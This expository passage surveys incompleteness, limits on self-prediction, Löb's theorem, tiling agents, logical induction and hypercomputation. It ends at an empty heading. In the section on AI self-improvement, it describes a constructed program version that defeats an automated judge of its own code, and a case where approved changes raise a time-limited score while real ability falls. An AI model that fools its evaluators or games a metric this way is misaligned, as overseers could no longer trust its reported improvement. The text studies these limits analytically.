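For every consistent theory T of the usual kind, there is a number L such that T never proves a statement of the form "the complexity of x is above L", where x is a particular text. Consider a program that searches T's proofs for a proof of such a statement and prints the x from the first one it finds. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, not counting the number L. If L is 20,000, which takes 15 bits to write, the program is 10,015 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print x, so x would have a complexity of at most 10,015.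 T could also prove this by checking the run, and would then contradict itself. Since T is consistent, the search never succeeds.

But nearly all long texts have a complexity above 20,000. Fewer than 2^20,001 programs have 20,000 bits or fewer, while 20,100 tosses of a fair coin can produce 2^20,100 different sequences, so the chance that the result has a complexity of 20,000 or less is under one in 6 × 10^29. We can therefore toss coins to produce statements that are almost certainly true and that T can't prove. The argument resembles an old paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twenty words", a phrase that seems to define the number in fewer than twenty words.

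### Adding the missing axiom

Adding G or Con(T) to T as a new axiom gives a theory that proves more, but a program can still list its axioms, so it has a Gödel sentence of its own. If we instead add every true statement about whole numbers, the resulting theory is complete and consistent, but no program can list its axioms, so it is no use to a reasoner that has to work from them.

We also have to choose the right axiom. T stays consistent whether we add G or its negation, so we can't choose between them by checking for contradictions. In practice, mathematicians seem to avoid bad choices. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes the empirical finding that theories which arise naturally in mathematics can be ranked in a single order of strength, although logicians can construct artificial theories that can't. "Natural" has no precise definition, so nobody has been able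 to prove a theorem about this pattern or turn it into a mechanical rule.

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) studies what happens if we keep adding axioms. We start with T₀ = T and add a consistency statement at each step, so that Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). We then combine all these theories into one, T_ω, where ω is the first position after all the whole numbers. T_ω is still incomplete, so we add Con(T_ω) to get the theory at position ω + 1, and so on. These positions, which continue past the whole numbers, are called ordinals.

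To write the statement Con(T_ω), we need a finite description of the infinitely many axioms of T_ω, and many descriptions are possible. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that different representations of the same ordinal generally lead to different theorems. Turing showed that for every true checkable universal statement, we can choose the representation so that the theory at position ω + 1 proves it.

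A simplified version of the trick shows where the proof comes from. We can describe a list of axioms as "the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if any even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this list contains exactly the axioms of PA. But the statement that the list is consistent implies Goldbach's conjecture, because an exception would put 0 = 1 on the list. Adding that statement as an axiom therefore assumes the conjecture, and nobody would be entitled to add it without already knowing that the conjecture is true. Walsh explains that Turing's proof works in the same way and makes no real use of the consistency statements added before that step. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem was "of no value" for proving something like Fermat's last theorem.

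Turing also conjectured that adding stronger axioms, of the form "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A, would make it possible to prove every true statement of arithmetic, not only the checkable universal ones. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that these axioms are not enough, but that slightly stronger ones, of the form "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)", are. With Feferman's axioms, for any true statement of arithmetic, some sequence starting from PA proves it.

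*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a shorter proof that reveals the hidden assumption. For any statement A of arithmetic, the proof constructs an ordering that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when A is true. If we add Feferman's axioms step by step along this ordering, the resulting theory can carry out induction along it, and A follows. But the steps are justified only if the ordering has no infinite descending sequence, and we can't know that without knowing that A is true.

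They also calculated how far the sequence has to go. Feferman's proof needed positions up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). The new proof needs only ω + 1 for statements such as "there are infinitely many twin primes", if true. It needs ω^n + 1 for true statements that begin with up to 2n + 1 alternating phrases "for every number" and "there is a number", starting with "for every number". These bounds are the best possible. Feferman's theorem therefore doesn't measure how deep a statement is, since a short sequence with a suitable description can prove a very difficult one.

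None of this lets a program avoid incompleteness. If we fix one description of the sequence, a program can list the axioms of the resulting theory, so the theory misses some truths. If we let the description vary with the statement, we have to find the right one, and no program can list exactly the descriptions that define ordinals. A program that chose descriptions by some rule would either amount to one formal theory again or sometimes choose a bad description, in which case it might prove something false.

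### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

New axioms can also shorten proofs of statements that the old theory can already prove. In 1936 Gödel compared arithmetic with theories that add sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. He observed that, for any computable bound, moving to a stronger theory can shorten some proofs by more than that bound.

Similarly, for any axiom A that T can't prove, there is no calculable function f such that every theorem of T with a proof of n symbols in T + A also has a proof of at most f(n) symbols in T. Suppose there were. For any statement C, "A or C" has a short proof in T + A, because it follows at once from A. If that proof has n symbols, we could find out whether T proves "A or C" by checking the finitely many texts of up to f(n) symbols. T proves "A or C" exactly when T + "not A" proves C, so we could decide what T + "not A" proves. But this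 theory is consistent, because T doesn't prove A, and no program can decide the theorems of a consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic.

If f(n) = 2^(2^n), for example, then some theorem of T has a proof of n symbols in T + A but no proof of 2^(2^n) symbols or fewer in T. Even for n = 10, 2^(2^n) is more than 10^308, and no physical computer could write out a proof that long. A reasoner that never accepts new axioms may therefore fail to prove a statement that its own axioms imply, because the shortest proof is too long.

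### Theories that escape

Some useful theories are complete, and a program can decide every question in them. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved this for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and in 1930 Thoralf Skolem proved it for multiplication alone. In 1948 Alfred Tarski proved it for the real numbers with both operations, and for Euclidean geometry, which we can translate into statements about real numbers using coordinates.

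These theories avoid incompleteness because they can't describe the runs of programs. With addition alone, every set of whole numbers that a formula can define eventually repeats in a fixed cycle, as the even numbers do. No formula can define the primes, which we need to state Goldbach's conjecture, or the numbers that record halting runs.

The completeness of Tarski's theory of the real numbers is more surprising, because the theory includes both addition and multiplication. But no formula in Tarski's language separates the whole numbers from the other reals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example x² + y² = 3, which has infinitely many solutions in real numbers and none in whole numbers. Tarski's method can always tell whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has real solutions, but no program can always tell whether one has whole-number solutions.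 If we add the sine function to Tarski's language, we lose completeness, because the whole numbers are exactly the values of x at which sin(πx) is zero, so every statement about whole numbers can be expressed.

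## Impossibility proofs about self-knowledge: predicting and trusting oneself

A consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Similar arguments limit how well a reasoner can predict its own actions and how far it can trust its own conclusions.

### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose a program P predicts whether an agent will turn left or right. We can build an agent A that runs P on A's own description, waits for the prediction, and turns the other way. Either P is wrong about A or P never answers. This argument has the same structure as the halting proof, with left and right in place of stopping and looping, but the predicted event is an ordinary action that takes a moment.

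The difficulty arises only if A gets the prediction before it acts, has time to go against it, and is disposed to do so. A second program could simulate A, including A's run of P, and record the correct prediction where A never reads it. Even P could truthfully print "A will do the opposite of whatever I predict". And if A always did what P predicted, P could print either answer and be right.

A reasoner that tries to predict its own choice acts as both P and A. If it predicts by running a complete copy of itself, the copy must first run a copy too, and the process never ends. It may have a shortcut, such as knowing that it always turns left, but by the same argument, no shortcut works for every agent.

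Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the argument to AI systems that propose changes to their own code. An automated judge, such as a test suite or a second model, must approve each new version if it is better and reject it otherwise. They construct a version that runs the judge on its own code, then gives the wrong output if the judge approves it and the right output if the judge rejects it. So no judge that always answers can be right about every version. Keeping the judge's code secret makes such a version harder to write, but one still exists.

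The construction fails under a time limit. If a version counts as good only when it finishes within T steps, the judge can simulate it for T steps and check the result. The simulation takes the judge more than T steps, so a version that runs the judge can't finish in time, and the judge correctly rejects it.

### Every predictor fails on some sequence

A predictor doesn't need an opponent who listens to it in order to fail. Consider programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and guess the next symbol before seeing it. For any such program p that always gives a guess, we can write down a sequence on which it is wrong every time. The first symbol is the opposite of p's guess when it has seen nothing, the second is the opposite of its guess after the first symbol, and so on:

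x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), ...

For example, let p guess whichever symbol has appeared more often, and 0 in a tie. It first guesses 0, so x₁ = 1. It then guesses 1, so x₂ = 0. The counts are now tied, so it guesses 0 and x₃ = 1. The sequence is 101010..., a simple alternating pattern, but p guesses every symbol wrong.

A program can print this sequence by running p and reversing its guesses, so the sequence is computable. Another predictor, which contains p and guesses the opposite, gets every symbol right. Every predictor has a computable sequence that defeats it, though no computable sequence defeats all predictors. Randomising the guesses doesn't help much. Shane Legg noted in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program can estimate the chance of each guess and print the less likely symbol, so a randomised predictor does no better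 than random guessing.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that learns every computable sequence. It gives each program that prints a sequence a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the program's length in bits. With a suitable way of writing programs, the weights add up to at most 1. The predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the symbols so far, then guesses whichever next symbol has more of the remaining weight.

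Each wrong guess by Solomonoff's predictor removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong symbol held at least half. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) is left. But a k-bit program that prints the true sequence always keeps its weight of 2^(−k), so m can't exceed k. For example, if a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes.

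Therefore no program can carry out Solomonoff's method. If one could, the sequence that defeats it would be computable, and some program of k bits would print it. The predictor would then make at most k mistakes on the sequence, but it is wrong about every symbol, a contradiction. The difficulty is that weighting a program that has printed nothing for a long time requires determining whether it will ever print another symbol, which is a halting question. A program can only approach the right weights, by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer and revising its estimates.

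### Strong predictors are long, and nobody can prove them strong

Legg asked whether a computable predictor with a short program could come close to Solomonoff's by learning a large class of sequences, where learning a sequence means making only finitely many mistakes on it. He proved that if a predictor learns every sequence that programs of up to n bits can print, its own program must have at least about n bits. For any predictor, a program only slightly longer can run it and print the opposite of each guess, so every short predictor fails on some sequence with a short program.

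A predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough. Most of its length stores one number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To guess the next symbol, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed far enough, then follows one that agrees with the symbols so far. It eventually settles on the right one. No program can calculate h for every n, so this construction gives no general way to find the predictor.

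Legg's second result adapts Chaitin's incompleteness proof, replacing complex texts with strong predictors. If a sound theory proved, for some large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, a short program could find the proof and print the predictor. The first result shows that no program that short can print such a predictor. Beyond some n, the theory therefore proves no such statement, although infinitely many are true. Legg put the cut-off for reasonable theories "in the order of 1000" bits, or about 125 characters of text, without deriving the figure.

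He concluded that we can't discover very strong predictors mathematically and that work on them must become mainly experimental. This goes a little further than the theorem, which rules out proving that a predictor learns *all* sequences up to a given complexity. Someone could still build such a predictor without being able to prove that it learns them all, or prove something useful about a narrower class of sequences.

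Legg also proved a result that limits the practical importance of the other two. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol. The same holds if we replace 2^n with any faster-growing computable function. So the only sequences that need long predictors are ones that nobody could ever compute very far. But the short predictor is extremely slow, because before each guess it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. A predictor that has to answer quickly fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute than its guesses, so speed limits real predictors much more than length does.

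### Löb's theorem

A reasoner that gives up on predicting itself might still want to trust its own proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) traces the search for logics that trust their own reasoning back at least to Hilbert. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that severely limits such trust.

Let T be a theory such as PA, and write □A for the statement, in T's language, that T proves A. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "□A → A", then T proves A.

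- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because it can check the proof.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because we can join two proofs together.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside T.

Gödel's method of self-reference also gives a sentence S for which T proves "S if and only if (□S → A)". Read loosely, S is the claim "if this sentence is provable, then A". Suppose T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following.

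1. S → (□S → A), from the definition of S.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), by the first fact.
3. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 2, by using the second fact twice.
4. □S → □□S, by the third fact.
5. □S → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → A, from line 5 and the assumption □A → A.
7. S, from line 6 and the definition of S.
8. □S, from line 7 by the first fact.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

Thus T proves "if T proves A, then A is true" only for sentences A that it proves. For example, PA doesn't prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it proves the conjecture itself. If A is 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to Con(T), so the second incompleteness theorem is a special case.

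Turing considered adding "if T proves A, then A" to T as an axiom for every A, but these axioms cover only proofs in T, not proofs in the resulting theory. Using the diagonal lemma, we can instead construct a theory U that has the axiom "if U proves A, then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, U then proves every A, including 0 = 1, so any such theory is inconsistent.

The same thing happens outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on a few standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once their language allows self-referential sentences. For knowledge, the usual assumption that whatever an agent knows is true is enough to cause the inconsistency. For belief, it is enough that the agent believes that it doesn't believe a contradiction, which is Löb's assumption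 with 0 = 1 for A. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described a problem that Löb's theorem poses for agents that build other agents. They wanted an agent that would approve building a very similar agent with the same goals, which could approve another in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

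Suppose that an agent has a goal G, such as "the reactor never overheats", and takes an action only when it has proved in a theory T that the action achieves G. It considers switching on a second agent that follows the same rule with the same theory. The first agent can prove that if the second takes an action b, then T proves "b achieves G". To approve the second agent, it must conclude from this that b achieves G. That step has the form "if T proves A, then A", and T proves a statement of this form only if it already proves A. The first agent would therefore have to check in advance every action that the second might take, so it might as well act by itself.

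The obstacle arises even if the second agent is an exact copy of the first, or the first agent itself at a later time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats all these cases as one problem of delegation, which becomes harder when an AI system must build a successor more intelligent than itself and still be able to trust it.

One reply is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axioms "if Tₙ proves A, then A". An agent that reasons with T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons with T₉, which can approve one that reasons with T₈, and so on. The tenth successor reasons with PA and can approve only agents that reason with weaker theories. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), written in response to the tiling work, notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two infinite sequences of agents in which each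 can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. The paper itself suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Even without Löb's theorem, an agent that insists on proof will pass up good changes. Moser and colleagues consider the Gödel machine, published by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, which rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change raises its expected score. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise. A change is an improvement only if the old program never does this, and no program can list all the programs that never do. But a program can list all the improvements that a theory proves. If the theory missed only finitely many, adding them would complete the list, which is impossible, so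 the theory must miss infinitely many.

AI developers approve new systems based on tests, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them. Moser and colleagues show that if the system proposes only finitely many changes at a time, a program can test them all under a time limit, never approve one that lowers the time-limited score, and always find one that raises it if there is one. But the time-limited score may be misleading. In one of their examples, a program can solve all ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve another, however long it runs. After five approved changes, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. They suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

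### Probabilities in place of proofs

A reasoner that needn't be certain can trust itself more. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities each day, while a slower process lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. The program is a "logical inductor" if no reasonably fast trading program can earn unlimited profits from its prices while risking only limited losses.

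This one condition has many consequences. Suppose f is any function that a program can calculate, however fast it grows. The probability that a logical inductor for PA assigns on day n to the statement "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent", which has no limit on proof length, never approaches 0 or 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove that statement. Similarly, if a fast program can list programs that never stop, the inductor learns to assign a probability near 0 to the nth one stopping within f(n) steps, even if PA can't prove that it runs forever.

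The inductor also handles self-referential sentences. Consider the sentence "on day n, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 80%". Garrabrant and colleagues ask us to imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who presents us with a similar claim about what we will believe at ten o'clock tomorrow. If we become sure that the claim is true, it is false, and if we become sure that it is false, it is true. As n grows, the inductor's probability for such sentences approaches 80%, so closely that no fast trading strategy can tell which side of 80% it will fall on.

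The inductor satisfies a weaker principle than the one Löb's theorem rules out. Roughly, the probability it gives A, conditional on its later giving A a probability above 90%, is at least about 90%. The threshold can't be perfectly sharp, because the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will be below 50%" is false whenever that future probability is 50% or more. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the threshold slightly, so the inductor can expect its future self to be wrong about a paradox and still trust it elsewhere.

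However, a logical inductor's guarantees all concern the long run. We could set every probability on day 23 to zero, and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical, with poor bounds on how soon it learns anything, and it has no method for choosing which questions to work on. In the limit, its probabilities predict sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's, up to a constant factor, but no program can calculate these limiting probabilities exactly.

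### Predicting one's equals

Two players of equal ability who try to predict each other face the same difficulty as an agent that tries to predict itself. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player tried to calculate the other's choice and respond to it, neither calculation would finish.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the regress by allowing some answers to be random. They imagine an oracle, a source of answers that programs can ask whether a program M's chance of printing 1 is above some number p. M may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if M's chance of printing 1 is above p, and no if M's chance of printing 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer at random.

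Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its chance of printing 1 were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always print 0. If its chance of printing 0 were above one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always print 1. Both cases are contradictions, so each chance is exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time. An agent that does the opposite of what the oracle says therefore acts like a coin toss, and the oracle's answers about it are correct. Similarly, two players of matching pennies who consult the oracle about each other each show heads half the time, which is the best either can do.

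No program can be such an oracle, because with p set at one half, its answers would solve the guessing task in Aaronson's proof of Rosser's theorem. A program can only approach the oracle's answers by repeatedly revising its own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct strategies that a program can approach in this way, for every game whose rules a program can follow. Some of these strategies come as close as we like to an equilibrium, where no player gains by switching strategies, even if the players don't know at the start which game they are in. But a real player has to move at some point and can't tell whether the current answer is final.

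## Whether any physical machine could escape these limits

The theorems about programs, proofs and self-knowledge apply to an AI on an ordinary digital computer, regardless of future discoveries in physics. They are certain to apply to a brain, or to a computer that works on some new principle, only if its physics does not let it compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

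*The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) defines the physical thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. The original Church–Turing thesis concerns a person calculating by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many equivalent definitions of calculation were all attempts to capture what such a person can do. Their agreement therefore supports the original thesis but is no evidence about what machines can do.

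In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing, argued for a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis from assumptions about nature. Arrighi and Dowek's version of his argument uses five assumptions.

- The laws of physics are the same everywhere.
- They are the same at all times.
- A region of finite size has only finitely many possible states.
- Influences travel at a limited speed, so a region's state after some fixed time depends only on what was within one unit of distance.
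- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a resting state, and it stays that way until something reaches it.

To prove the result, we divide space into cubes one unit wide. Each cube has the same finite list of possible states, and only finitely many cubes are not at rest, so a finite text can describe all of space. A cube's next state depends only on its own state and those of the 26 cubes around it, and the laws are uniform, so one finite table gives the next state of every cube at every step. A program with this table can calculate the state of the world after any number of steps.

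Arrighi and Dowek also show that the conclusion fails if we drop any one assumption. If a cube could hold any whole number, a law of nature might turn n into an even number when the nth program halts and an odd number when it doesn't. If the laws could change over time, they might flip a bit at the nth step exactly when the nth program halts. Gandy noted that his conclusion is false for some machines in Newtonian physics, which sets no upper limit on speed. He also excluded machines that vary continuously.

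Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed the broader principle that a single computing machine working by finite means could perfectly simulate any physical system that can exist. He gave this principle the same standing as the conservation of energy. No experiment tests energy conservation directly, because the law doesn't specify how to measure energy, but a well-tested theory that contradicted the law would refute it.

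Deutsch's main physical evidence came from black hole thermodynamics. If that theory is right, a system inside a surface of area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, G the gravitational constant and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a surface of one square metre, this is about e^(10^69), which is finite, as Gandy's third assumption requires.

### Quantum computers

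A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in any of a continuous range of states between 0 and 1, so Gandy's third assumption, as stated, is false for it. But measuring a qubit gives only 0 or 1. A program can predict the measurements on n qubits by storing 2^n numbers, about 10^15 for 50 qubits, and updating them by matrix multiplication at each step. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* conclude that quantum computers may save an exponential amount of time without changing what is computable. Deutsch had already shown that his universal quantum computer computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine.

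Quantum computers still offer important gains in speed. They could factor large numbers exponentially faster than the best known ordinary method. Searching an unsorted list would speed up less, taking about a thousand steps instead of a million.

The basic rules of quantum theory permit operations that no quantum computer can perform. They require only that a system's evolution be unitary, meaning that it is reversible and keeps the total probability at 1. In 1997 Michael Nielsen pointed out that these rules allow an operation that takes a number i and a bit, and flips the bit exactly when the ith program halts. Applying it twice restores the original bit, so it is reversible. Arrighi and Dowek rule out this operation by adding quantum versions of Gandy's assumptions, including one that states be described only by numbers that a program can handle exactly. Their theorem, like Gandy's, depends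 on its assumptions, and they ask whether one of these, a limited density of information, is compatible with modern physics.

### Oracles for the halting problem

If some machine did escape these limits, we could analyse it using the oracle, an idea Turing introduced in his 1939 paper on ordinals. An oracle for the halting problem takes any program and input and correctly reports, in one step, whether the program stops. The only thing Turing said about the nature of an oracle was that it couldn't be a machine.

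A program that can consult this oracle could settle any checkable universal statement with one question, including Goldbach's conjecture and the consistency of ZFC.

A machine with an oracle that decides halting for ordinary programs still can't decide halting for programs that consult the oracle. If some program H could, we could build a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H outputs. The oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and D consults the oracle. A second, stronger oracle could answer questions about programs like D, but programs that consult the second oracle would have a halting problem of their own, and so on without end.

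The twin prime question is naturally one for the second oracle. The first oracle can tell us whether any twin primes lie above a given n, because a search for them stops exactly when they exist. A program could ask it this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first "no". That program stops exactly when there are finitely many twin primes, but we can't ask the first oracle whether it stops, because the program itself consults that oracle.

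If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a program with a halting oracle can extend it to a theory that is both consistent and complete, which no ordinary program can do. The program goes through all the statements of arithmetic and asks the oracle whether adding each one to the axioms so far would lead to a contradiction. If not, it adds the statement, and otherwise it adds the negation. But the resulting theory must contain false statements. If all its statements were true, it would correctly settle whether each program with a halting oracle stops, and one such program could then decide halting for all of them, which is impossible.

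### Unlimited speed and unlimited precision

Hypercomputation is computing something that no Turing machine can. The simplest proposal is a machine that does each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, the machine finishes infinitely many steps within two seconds. To decide whether a program halts, it can start with the answer "runs forever", run the program, and change the answer if the program stops, so the answer is final after two seconds.

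The 61st step would take about 10^−18 seconds, in which light travels roughly the width of an atom. From then on, the working parts would have to be smaller than atoms or move faster than light. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) add in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* that the machine's energy needs would grow exponentially. They reviewed the main proposals for hypercomputation and found that each relies on at least one unphysical resource.

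Another proposal relies on infinite precision instead of infinite speed. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann studied neural networks in which signals pass round in loops. If the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) are fractions, these networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Arbitrary real weights let them compute more, because the digits of a real number can encode information that no Turing machine can compute. For example, the nth binary digit of one weight could be 1 exactly when the nth program halts, and the network could read off the digits one at a time.

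Edwin Beggs and colleagues have analysed many idealised ways of measuring a physical quantity, and in each, the time needed to read the nth digit grows exponentially with n. If the first binary digit took a microsecond and each later one took twice as long, the 100th would take over a million times the age of the universe. Slowness alone doesn't rule out a counterexample to the physical thesis, which sets no time limit. A more serious objection is that physical quantities probably don't have endless digits. The length of a metre rod has a clear meaning only down to about the width of an atom, which is roughly the 33rd binary digit, and an ordinary program can store a table of 33 answers.

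A more efficient code stores more answers in each digit. Chaitin defined a number whose first n binary digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. But extracting the answers requires running programs until the ones that have halted account for the stored digits, and no computable function of n limits how long this takes.

Even with infinite precision, someone would have to set the weight to the right value. Siegelmann and Jérémie Cabessa later proposed networks whose weights are always fractions but change over time. Broersma and colleagues object that the changes come from outside, as a list of ever more precise numbers that must itself be uncomputable to give the network any extra power. A group hoping to build a hypercomputer from optical parts conceded in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (2010) that noise would limit the machine's precision and might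 defeat the attempt.

### Computing near a black hole

In general relativity, two clocks that take different paths can record very different times between meetings. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, known as Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run forever by its own clock while its entire history lies in the past of an event that an observer reaches in a finite time. In the early 1990s, Mark Hogarth described how to use this for computation. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002), Gábor Etesi and István Németi developed a version that uses a rotating black hole.

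*Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) illustrates the scheme with Goldbach's conjecture. A computer orbits the black hole and searches for an exception, while an observer falls in and heads for a second horizon inside the first. If the computer finds an exception, it sends the observer a signal. If the observer reaches the inner horizon without having received one, the conjecture is true. In either case, the observer can't leave the black hole to report the result.

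Németi and his colleagues maintain that a computer using a black hole to escape these limits would conflict with no accepted scientific principle, and that people might one day build one. But it would need to run forever with unlimited memory, and physicists expect black holes to evaporate after a finite time. Radiation and anything else that fell into the black hole over an endless future would also reach an observer inside it in a finite time, and its energy would grow without limit near the inner horizon. This might destroy the observer or the horizon itself.

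A more general doubt is whether these spacetimes could form at all. According to *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture*, they all lack global hyperbolicity, which roughly means that the state of the whole universe at one moment doesn't determine everything that happens later. Roger Penrose conjectured that realistic matter never produces such a spacetime. Physicists have not settled his conjecture, so the black-hole proposal is harder to dismiss than the accelerating machine.

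### Kieu's quantum procedure

In *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* (2003), Tien Kieu claimed to have a quantum procedure for Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem of telling which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. The procedure uses a system with one state for each choice of whole numbers. A state's energy is the square of the difference between the two sides of the equation. For x² = 2, the energies for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 1, 4 and 49. A solution would have energy 0, but the lowest energy is 1, so the equation has none.

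To find the lowest-energy state, Kieu starts with a simpler system in its own lowest state and slowly changes it into the target system. A theorem of quantum mechanics guarantees that the system stays in its lowest state if the change is slow enough, but it is hard to know how slow that is. Kieu proposed testing whether one state turns up in more than half of the measurements, in which case it is the lowest. He proved this for systems with two states and argued that it extends to systems with infinitely many.

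Warren Smith then published what he described as three counterexamples. Kieu called them "apparent" in *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities*, but credited Smith's criticism with leading to a counterexample.

A more general objection doesn't depend on the test. If a program could calculate the system's evolution as accurately as needed, it could carry out the procedure itself and decide Hilbert's tenth problem, which no program can do. So the procedure can work only if no program can approximate the evolution that accurately. If a laboratory version represented the whole numbers as photon counts, limited energy would also limit the numbers the system could reach, and an ordinary program could try all of those.

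### Recognising a hypercomputer

Suppose a box prints "halts" or "runs forever" for any program. Running the program can disprove the answer "runs forever" but never confirm it. An ordinary program could also have stored the box's answers to any finite set of tests, so no such set can show that the box does more than a Turing machine.

Where mathematicians can prove that a program never stops, we can check the box's answer against the proof. But a box that agrees with every proof we find might just contain a good theorem prover, and we would most want its answers where we have no proof.

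Deutsch replies that we are in the same position with pocket calculators. We have never checked most of their possible answers, and checking would only mean comparing one machine with another. We trust them because we believe the physical theory behind their design. If a theory had passed many other tests and implied that a certain device decides halting, we could trust the device for the same reason. We could also run an ordinary computer that lists halting programs as it finds them, and a single disagreement with the device would refute the theory.

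This is a good answer to the claim that we could never have any evidence, but the comparison with calculators is too generous. A calculator works even if the theory behind it is slightly wrong, whereas the proposed hypercomputers need a theory to hold at unlimited speed, precision or duration, and experiments test theories only within limits. Newton's mechanics passed two centuries of demanding tests, and a physicist in 1850 could have cited it in support of the accelerating machine. It turned out to be wrong at high speeds and small sizes, where that machine relies on it.

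### A claim about nature

No mathematical proof can establish the physical Church–Turing thesis, because it depends on which laws of physics are true. Konstantine Arkoudas argues that the thesis isn't empirical, because a physical process counts as a computation only under some interpretation, and physics doesn't study interpretations. But once we have agreed how to read a device's output, whether the output matches the correct halting answers is a question of fact.

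The evidence for the thesis is good. Broersma and colleagues found no sign that anyone could build any of the proposed hypercomputers, and *Practical intractability* (2012) concludes that a new physical theory might allow one but that no existing theory comes close to doing so. The support from Gandy's theorem is weaker than it may look, since nobody knows whether nature is discrete in the way he assumed.

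Continuous systems are the main gap in the case for the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical machine can compute what a program cannot. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start in a state that a program can calculate and evolve into one that no program can approximate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether such a starting state is physically possible, and whether the thesis is true. Physical models whose long-run behaviour is undecidable are not counterexamples, as long as a program can simulate them step by step. Penrose has proposed that the brain already uses uncomputable physics, but his main argument comes from Gödel's theorem, not from experiments.

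## Constructions in physics: models whose long-run behaviour is undecidable

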